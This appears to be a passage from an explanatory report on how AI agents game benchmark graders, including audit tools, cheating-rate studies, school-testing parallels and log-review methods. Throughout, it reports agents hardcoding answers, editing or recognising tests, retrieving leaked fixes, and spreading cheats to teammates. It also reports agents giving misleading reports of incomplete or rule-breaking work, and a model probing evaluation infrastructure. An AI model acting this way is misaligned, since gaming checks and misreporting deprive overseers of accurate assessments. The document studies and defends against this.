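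A grader's errors matter much more when an agent seeks them out. If the agent can see test results while it works, it may keep changing its patch until the tests pass, whether or not the bug is fixed. Training that rewards passing tests also encourages this. The wrong patches it submits are then the kind the tests accept, so a specificity (the share of wrong patches the grader rejects) measured on ordinary mistakes no longer applies. Correcting scores with that specificity may be least accurate for the highest-scoring agents, because stronger agents are likely to be better at finding such patches.

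Sensitivity can also differ between agents. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` from its training can pass the Pylint task, while a model that solves the same problem but chooses a different name fails.

It is safer to review a random sample of each agent's own runs. Suppose reviewers check 40 of the 120 passes and find six bad patches, then check 40 of the 80 failures and find five good ones. They can estimate that 85% of the passes and 12.5% of the failures were real repairs, which makes 102 + 10 = 112 repairs, or 56% of the 200 runs. This method works even if the grader's error rates differ between agents. It still relies on the reviewers being right, so they need to know about possible shortcuts to avoid accepting the same bad patches the grader did.

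### Auditing a benchmark before release

A random sample of ordinary runs may not reveal a flaw that no agent has used yet. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for such flaws before an evaluation. The agent works out how the benchmark produces its scores and searches for weak points. It then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, using only information and actions available in a normal run.

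BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw:

- The agent and the grader share an environment without proper separation.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code or commands that came from the agent.
- Text in the agent's output can influence an LLM judge.
- Text matching is too loose.
- The scoring rules leave gaps.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions that it does not need.

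BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how serious the problem is, because many flaws affect only one task, while a single flaw can affect every task in a benchmark.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, almost all the original shortcuts had stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair on these four reduced the share of tasks open to shortcuts to below 10%, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no more shortcuts, though another auditor still might. Repairs worked poorly where the agent could influence the grading process, because fixing that requires a new design.

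Dan and colleagues made such a change to the SWE-bench Pro grader. The old grader ran in the environment where the agent had just worked, so changes outside the patch could affect the result. The new one applies the patch to a fresh copy and runs the tests there. This also prevents accidents, such as a leftover file that makes the grader test the old code instead of the agent's. But a fresh copy is not always enough. SWE-bench Verified also grades patches separately, and BenchJack still found a way for a patch to influence the reported results.

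BenchJack's near-perfect scores show that agents could use these flaws, not that they had done so. If the grader for the 200 bug-repair tasks has a flaw that affects every task, any of the 120 passes could be false, but all of them could also be real. The team has to check the runs to find out how often the agent used the flaw, and it should repair the flaw even if the agent never used it, because a later agent may find it. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues did see some agents alter software components outside their patches when the agents could not download a fix.

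Auditors can also search for unintentional mistakes in tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit, in which an AI agent reads each task's instructions, environment and grading rules and cites evidence for any fault. It reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 14.1% for programming benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, where grading more often depends on LLM judges and complicated criteria.

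Experts checked 56 of the major faults the audit reported and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% including partial matches. The audit also found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently decided to fix. The audit is therefore useful for choosing which tasks people should examine, but not reliable enough to justify deleting tasks automatically.

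Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared an auditor's findings when it read only a task's instructions and test files with its findings when it could also read records of past runs. The auditor marked more tasks as having major faults when it had the records, on nearly every benchmark in the comparison. The records revealed problems that appear only when an agent works on the task, such as an environment that has changed since the benchmark's release. The instructions and test files alone were often better for finding ambiguous wording and leaked tests.

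## Measuring how far the score is being gamed

A flaw in a grader raises a score only if the agent or its developer exploits it. The agent may do this during a run. A developer can also do it unknowingly, by trying many versions of an agent and keeping the one that scores best. Goodhart's law covers both cases, but they need different remedies.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant write $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the measure that people optimise in its place. For bug repair, $G$ could be the number of bugs an agent really repairs and $M$ the number of its patches that pass the tests. Pursuing $M$ can go wrong in four ways:

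- **Regressional:** $M$ equals $G$ plus an error, so whoever picks the highest $M$ also tends to pick a lucky error. The scaffold with the best score is probably good, but probably also lucky.
- **Extremal:** $M$ tracks $G$ over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. If one agent's program passes 70% of the visible tests and another's passes 30%, the first is probably better. Once every program passes nearly all of them, the score says little about which one works.
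- **Causal:** Somebody changes $M$ in a way that does not affect $G$. Successful runs are often short because easy bugs take few steps. A developer who therefore limits every run to ten steps gets shorter runs but no extra repairs.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody with a different aim acts on $M$. An agent whose training rewarded passing tests may write code that recognises the tests, although its developer wanted working software.

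These variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and every imperfect measure is subject to the regressional one. The adversarial variant can occur without hostility, as in a story Manheim and Garrabrant include, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them for the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its predictions because the language models of the time were too weak to actively manipulate a measure, but agents now can.

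### Where the optimisation happens

Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned a reward. Developers then compare versions of the model, the prompts and the scaffold, and keep the ones that score well. The agent also searches during the run, when it writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. Training and developers' choices also affect scores on tests with fixed questions, but the model can't search this way on those tests because it answers once and gets no feedback.

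This search can turn a small error rate in a grader into a large chance of passing a wrong patch. Suppose an agent submits ten different patches, all of them wrong, and the tests accept a wrong patch 5% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one patch passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Successive patches usually resemble each other, which lowers the chance. An agent that uses the error messages to work out what the tests check could raise the chance well above 40%.

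### Picking the best of 20 versions

The team that published the best of 20 equally good scaffolds gained about six points entirely from regressional Goodhart. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard error here is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 200}$, or about 3.5 points, so the expected excess is about 6.5 points.

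| Versions tried | Expected excess with 200 tasks | Expected excess with 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 4.3 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, and quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. It is also smaller if the scaffolds tend to fail on the same bugs, which is likely when they share a model. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the excess for 20 versions and 200 tasks falls to about 4.6 points.

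Usually some versions really are better. Suppose the true rates of the 20 scaffolds vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best one averages 67.5%. Bayes' rule gives the expected true rate of a scaffold with score $M$:

$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(M - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate, $\tau$ the spread of the true rates and $\sigma$ the standard error. For a score of 67.5% this gives about 62%, so the team will report a gain of more than seven points when the real gain is about two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with because this correction exists. Running the chosen version once on fresh tasks also works, and doesn't require knowing $\tau$.

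The correction assumes normally distributed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law then stays weak. But if very large errors are common enough (technically, if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Shortcuts can produce such errors. If 19 scaffolds repair 60% of the bugs and the twentieth repairs only 50% but exploits a flaw that lifts its score to 90%, the team will almost certainly choose the twentieth, even though it repairs the fewest bugs.

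### Tasks with no honest solution

A team can calculate the effect of its own selection, but it needs an experiment to measure how often an agent cheats. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems, and a model altered their tests to contradict the descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any pass means the agent disobeyed them.

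For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discarded every task that either passed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the remaining one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

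An agent that can repair a bug has less reason to cheat, so the 76% rate on impossible tasks is not an estimate of how many of its ordinary passes are false. Zhong and colleagues also made cheating easy by letting agents read and change the tests and submit up to ten times. But benchmarks contain impossible tasks by accident. If 10 of the 200 bug-repair tasks had contradictory tests, and the agent could see them and cheated 76% of the time, it would gain about eight false passes, or four percentage points. An honest agent would fail all ten, so faulty tests can give the less honest of two agents an advantage.

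*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had made impossible. A model taking the test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Evaluators can also plant shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) presents a way to build them into an environment so that software can always detect when an agent uses one. This avoids arguments about whether a run counts as cheating. The method misses shortcuts the evaluator never thought of, and an agent might recognise a planted one as a trap.

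### Visible and hidden tests

Impossible tasks measure a tendency to cheat. To measure how much a score overstates the quality of the work, evaluators can give the agent one set of tests and grade it on another. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. In the database task, the visible tests check individual features, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. The hidden tests combine the features, as real queries would, but require nothing that the description doesn't mention. The gap is

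$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes.

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points. Gaps were larger for bigger programs, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap.

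Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler instead wrote 2,900 lines that stored answers to the test inputs, which is clearly gaming. But a programmer who honestly builds each feature and then fails to make them work together would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a lack of skill would produce the same pattern. The gap is therefore a poor measure of cheating, though it is a good measure of how far the visible score misleads a buyer.

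*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) avoided the difference in difficulty by hiding a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Failing a hidden test still did not prove cheating. On 145 clearly specified problems, Claude Code wrote six programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden one. The researchers read the code and judged two of the six to be honest attempts with a mistake. One contained stored answers, and three used a rule of thumb that worked for many inputs without solving the problem. Three other programs that used rules of thumb passed all the hidden tests as well.

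### What audit tests found in schools

Education researchers compared visible and hidden tests decades earlier. In the 1980s, many American states and districts began to judge schools by their test scores, and the scores rose. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) checked whether one large city district's results held up on a test that its teachers were not preparing pupils for. This is now called an *audit test*.

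The district used a commercial test, Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. The median school's result in third-grade mathematics fell by about half a school year at the switch and had recovered by 1990. That year Koretz and colleagues gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. After they adjusted for the tests' different national norms, the median school scored about six school months lower on Test C than on Test B. Five schools scored at least a year lower, one of them more than three years lower. In reading, the median school did about equally well on both tests.

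The pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a *parallel form* of Test B, with new questions built to the same plan. The results were within one school month of the official ones. Neither low motivation nor familiarity with particular questions therefore explains the six months, although practice on the official test may have hidden a small effect of either.

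This is a problem for anyone who relies on hidden tests, because new questions of the same kind revealed no inflation in mathematics, while a differently built test revealed more than half a school year of it. EvilGenie's random hidden tests resemble the parallel form. They can catch an agent that memorized the visible answers, but may miss one that has learned what this kind of test usually checks. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* are closer to Test C. Koretz and colleagues could use national norms to adjust for the difficulty of their two tests, but agent benchmarks have no such norms. A team could get a rough substitute by asking programmers who never saw the visible tests to do some of the tasks. If their programs do 15 points worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, 15 points of an agent's gap probably reflect difficulty.

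*Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence for inflation "less than abundant" and objects that this study did not identify its district or tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality. Much broader data now exist. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared 628 two-year trends on state tests with trends on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and has low stakes for schools. State scores rose faster by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Part of that gap may come from differences in what the tests cover. The two sets of trends had an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83, so the inflated tests still contained considerable information about real progress.

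### Attempts, successful shortcuts and shares of passes

Published cheating rates for agents range from below 1% to above 90%, and much of this variation comes from what the evaluators counted.

In July 2026 AISI reported on tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. It defined cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. An LLM monitor read each trajectory and flagged attempts, whether or not they worked. Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. More capable models did not cheat more or less often. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss attempts. The US agency NIST likewise describes its own counts as what its current tool detected. AISI staff also review trajectories by hand before publishing capability results and, as far as they know, successful cheating has not inflated any published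 results.

The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. On 25 scenarios that test for reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One cheat in 25 runs would be 4%, so the 0.8% must average over several runs per scenario, and it may still reflect only a few cheats. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that even small rates matter, because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

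The *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports cheating as a share of successful runs. On tasks that take eight hours or more, METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs. If a quarter of all runs on those tasks succeeded, that would be at least 4% of all runs.

Suppose reviewers examine the 200 bug-repair runs, of which 120 passed. They find that the agent tried a shortcut in 40 runs, and that the shortcut produced a pass in 18 of them. When they rerun those 18 tasks without the shortcut, the agent still repairs half of those bugs.

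| What the team reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Runs that passed by a shortcut | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| Passes that used a shortcut | 18 of 120 | 15% |
| Score inflation | 9 of 200 | 4.5 points |

Of the four figures for this agent, the attempt rate is the most useful for deciding how closely to supervise it, since a failed attempt can still do damage. Score inflation is the relevant figure for judging the agent's ability, and nobody can calculate it from the attempt rate alone.

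The measured cheating rate depends as much on the scenarios as on the denominator. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's tests, 11% of the time in the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark, and never in a set of experiments from November 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

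*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports those experiments, 17 in total with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code to satisfy the test. When working alone, 7% of the agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna broke the instructions.

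Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record but not the sentence.

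Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat no longer implies that cheating is allowed, but it still shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

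Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the networks' second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest solution could pass, so the rates don't predict how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. The experiments do show that a rate measured on isolated agents may not hold for a team. Runs that share a record also aren't independent. If one cheat can lead to 50 others, 200 such runs contain much less information than 200 separate ones, and the usual confidence interval is too narrow.

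### When the agent's reading is reasonable

One objection to all these rates is that some of the "cheating" is a fair reading of a vague task. The nine ambiguous problems in EvilGenie support this objection. In some of them, several outputs are correct but the tests accept only one, occasionally an arbitrary one, so it is hard for an agent to pass without storing the expected answer. Three commercial agents did this in 9 of 27 runs on the ambiguous problems (33%) and in 4 of 435 runs on the clear ones (0.9%). A contractor told to make all the tests pass might do the same or ask the client, but these agents could not ask. AISI found that models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time and often called the action allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

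Even if the agent interpreted the instructions reasonably, the score is still misleading, because a stored answer is no evidence that the agent can solve the problem. Evaluators making a claim about ability should therefore discount passes that rely on stored answers, whether or not the agent was dishonest.

The objection is stronger when the claim is about the agent's honesty, or when somebody has to decide what to fix. Retraining a model because it misread a vague instruction would be a mistake if a clearer instruction solves the problem. Gabor and colleagues report the ambiguous problems separately, so readers can see how much of the behaviour depends on them. Sometimes the evaluator's idea of the intended solution is wrong. If the client would have been happy with the agent's shortcut, the task should allow it.

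### Clearer rules, hidden tests and several metrics

Clearer rules can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared instructions of varying strictness on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest, which told the agent to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with loose instructions and 54% with strict ones.

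Letting agents flag the task for a person and end the run worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Vaid found that admitting in a note that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Results obtained under strict rules also support a narrower claim, because an agent that behaves well under a carefully worded prompt may behave worse for a customer who writes "make the tests pass".

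Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks because agents lost legitimate feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the ordinary scores. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but not against agents that wrote code to recognise the tests. Limiting submissions has a smaller effect. Allowing several raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

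Hidden tests lose their value if developers keep choosing versions by the hidden score, because luck then inflates the winner's score even if no agent ever sees the tests. Choosing by the visible score can also do harm. In *SpecBench*, OpenAI's agent Codex had its largest gap under a search method that always kept the candidate with the best visible score. But the agent OpenCode did better under that method than under a branching search, so Zhao and colleagues can't recommend one method for every agent.

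Using several metrics helps to the extent that they fail in different ways. If two sets of tests each accept 20% of wrong patches and their errors are independent, 4% of wrong patches pass both. If both sets accept the same wrong patches, the figure stays at 20%. Developers can also optimise an average of five metrics just as they can optimise a single one, so it is safer to keep at least one metric out of tuning.

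A metric that people game can still be useful alongside one that they don't. NAEP trends are unbiased, but they are imprecise because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils. State tests cover nearly all pupils, but their scores rise too fast. reardon and colleagues found that state trends, once corrected for their average bias and for noise, can estimate the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP results do. A team could similarly score its agents on a large public benchmark and use a small private set to estimate and correct for the usual inflation in the public scores. That correction would fail for an agent that games the public benchmark far more than the others do, so each new agent needs at least some runs on the private set.

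## Reading trajectories to find out how scores were earned

A private test set can show that an agent's public scores are too high, but someone has to read the trajectories to find out which passes are false and how the agent got them.

### From thinking aloud to log files

*Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (Ercikan and Pellegrino, 2017) defines a *response process* as the thoughts, strategies and behaviour of test takers while they interpret and solve a task. The *Standards* list evidence about response processes among the five kinds of validity evidence, but test developers rarely collect this kind.

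A chapter by Jacqueline Leighton in the same book recommends collecting this evidence by having pupils think aloud while they solve a problem, with the interviewer saying only "keep talking" when they fall silent for ten seconds. What pupils say afterwards is weaker evidence, because it may reflect their theory of how they solved the problem. At least two trained raters then compare the transcript with a model of the expected steps that the researchers wrote beforehand.

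Eye tracking and response times provide a second kind of evidence. Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, tracked the eyes of 26 students as they answered multiple-choice medical questions. Working backwards from the options to the question was associated with wrong answers. Computerised tests also log response times, and *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* describes how researchers classify answers given in less than a threshold time as guesses.

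A trajectory has rough counterparts to all of these. The agent's actions resemble a click log, its written reasoning resembles thinking aloud, and its closing message resembles an explanation given afterwards. The scaffold can record all three for every run with little effort.

The weaknesses carry over too. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* explains that people who think aloud may leave things out or get them wrong, and that talking can change how they think. Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, warn that digital logs look more objective than they are. A log records exactly when someone clicked, but any claim about why they clicked is an inference that needs its own evidence.

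### What agents write about their own work

An agent's closing message is the least reliable part of a trajectory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Reviewers can spot the omission in the log, which lists the files the agent opened.

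*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what agents reported after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. Among the six models that broke rules most often, each disclosed the violation in only 1 to 9 of its 19 or 20 cases, while each of the other six did so in most of its cases. Agents' reports are therefore least useful for checking the models that break rules most often.

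Agents are often franker in their written reasoning. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly all cheating agents recognised what they were doing. But they called it a hack, hardcoding or cheating in only 34% of cases, so a search for those words would miss most cases. Reasoning can also contradict an agent's actions. *CheatBench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not read a colleague's designs and then immediately opened them.

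Reviewers should therefore rely on actions to establish what happened, and use the reasoning as a clue to why. Sometimes the developer does not make the reasoning available. A model can also recall a solution without taking any action that a reviewer could find, as the memorised answers on Frontier Science showed.

### Reviewing runs step by step

Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations describe a method in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar one. With some differences in order, both consist essentially of the following steps.

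Evaluators should keep full logs, including the instructions and tools the agent received, every output, action and error message, the final submission, and the grader's input and decision. Without the instructions, for example, a reviewer cannot tell whether a web search broke a rule.

It helps to write a coding scheme, which is a set of labels with definitions and examples of what does and does not count. The scheme is easier to write after reading some runs, including successes that took suspiciously few steps. Dubois and colleagues investigated why agents had done badly on a set of hacking tasks, and noticed that some were refusing to do them. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, so they defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They later widened one category to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable.

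Trajectories can be too long to read in full, so a quick search first selects passages to review. The search should err toward selecting too many, since nobody will look at the passages it drops.

Several LLM judges should label each trajectory, and each judge should cite the messages that support its label, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the log. Disagreement between judges often means that the labelling scheme is unclear.

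**Checking against human labels.** People label a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts. In the refusal study, the LLM judge scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, the researcher who built the judge also wrote the human labels. After changing the definition, the team tested the new one on the same sample, whereas Kirgis and colleagues recommend a fresh sample. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, so a judge looking for subtle shortcuts would probably do much worse.

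**Comparing the labels with the scores shows whether shortcuts inflated the results.** Shortcuts do not inflate the score if nearly all of them occur in failed runs. If they occur in passes, the team has to decide how to treat those passes. For example, the agent that passed 120 of 200 bug-repair tasks used a shortcut in 18 of those passes, and it repaired nine of those 18 bugs when it could not use the shortcut.

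| Treatment of the 18 passes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 102 of 200 | 51% |
| Discard the runs | 102 of 182 | 56% |
| Rerun without the shortcut | 111 of 200 | 55.5% |

Rerunning gives the best estimate of ability. Discarding the runs gives a similar estimate here, but only because the agent could do about as well on those 18 tasks as on the others. If it had used shortcuts only when it was stuck, discarding the runs would overstate its ability. Counting them as failures understates ability but gives developers a reason to prevent shortcuts.

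Reviewers also find faults that lower scores. In the airline section of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a reference answer that contradicted the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 models passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half. This goes a little far, because the figures imply that the models consistently passed under 2% of the faulty tasks, and removing the half of a test that models almost never pass roughly doubles any average. The corrected figure describes only the 25 sound tasks, and nobody knows how the agents would do on repaired versions of the others.

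One objection to LLM judges is that they are expensive and bring back the problems of LLM grading. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the task, and that judging costs less than running the agent because a judge reads a trajectory only a few times, while the agent processes its growing record at every step. The first point is convincing for a question like "did the agent open this file?", but less so for "would this patch work in general?", which may be as hard as the original task.

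### CAISI's search through its old logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, applied this kind of review to evaluations it had already run. Hamin and Edelman, who published the results in late 2025, sort the cheating into *solution contamination*, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

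| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the hidden string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the specified weakness | 4.8% |

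The small percentages are based on very few runs. CAISI found four cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read newer code twice and o4-mini gamed the tests on five tasks. The CVE-Bench cases involved five models but clustered on a few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8% probably reflects those tasks more than the models. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

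The models also date from 2024 and 2025. In Cursor's later study of SWE-bench Pro, 63% of one model's successful runs had retrieved the fix. The benchmark and model were different, so the two figures cannot be read as a trend, but low rates in old logs are weak evidence that a new agent's rate will be low.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three models reviewed each trajectory. Each model received the trajectory, its original score, the intended solution and a coding scheme written for that benchmark. The scheme had examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for unforeseen kinds of cheating. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results include only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case. That should have removed most false alarms, but it could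 not recover cases the models had missed, so the rates, like AISI's, are lower bounds.

Without the intended solution, the reviewers often mistook a legitimate find for a shortcut, because puzzle designers hide the secret strings in many odd places. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers' reliability "improved significantly" once they had the solution, but gives no figures. The reviewers also had trouble telling from the trajectory whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score as well.

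Some of the faults were in CAISI's own instructions. The Cybench prompt did not forbid agents from looking up answers online. The CVE-Bench prompt banned them from seeking any further information about the weakness, although human security researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new rules allow agents to inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the weakness, and warn that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow agents to install software and access a list of approved sites. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

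CAISI's *Background* counts an unintended solution as cheating whether or not the model should have known better, so the cheating rates don't measure how honest the models were.

### HackDetect: from exposure to credit

A suspicious action does not by itself make a score misleading. Shao and colleagues based their audit method, HackDetect, on three conditions: the evaluation exposed a shortcut, the run used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. HackDetect does not count an agent that reads a hidden file but ignores the contents, or one that copies hidden answers and scores zero. It counts an empty submission that earns full marks because the score is still wrong, even though the agent exploited nothing.

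HackDetect first reconstructs what the task was meant to require and which resources it allowed. A filter then selects candidate passages, and an LLM judge evaluates them one at a time. The judge can read the stored files but cannot run anything, and it must cite the exact events or lines behind each link. Finally, the system checks that the cited passages exist and compares the verdict with the submission and the grader's record.

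Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks.

| Trajectories | Audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| Preselected suspicious runs from five benchmarks | 478 | 55 (11.5%) |
| Four other benchmarks | 557 | 21 (3.8%) |
| Five sets with no flagged runs | 820 | 0 (0%) |

Three quarters of the flagged runs come from Frontier Science, so the overall rate of 18% is not a meaningful estimate. The 494 Frontier Science runs also include only the passes from 960 attempts. The auditors preselected runs that looked suspicious from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench. HackDetect flagged 21.7% of the preselected SWE-bench Verified runs, but because of that selection, the rate across all runs on the benchmark is probably lower.

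Four of the five sets with no flagged runs are internal tests, whose solutions may be harder to find online. The smallest of the five has 60 runs, so its true rate of flagged runs could still be as high as about 5%.

To measure accuracy, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand.

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Genuine derivation | 2 | 10 |
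| Memorised, no tools used | 0 | 3 |

HackDetect found 29 of the 38 copied solutions, so its *recall* (the share of real cases it finds) was 76%. Of its 31 flags, 29 were right, which gives a *precision* of 94%. It missed more cases than it invented, so the count of 331 is probably too low. The sample had 38 real cases for every 31 flags, and applying that ratio to the whole set gives

$$331 \times \frac{38}{31} \approx 406$$

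or 82% of the 494 passes.

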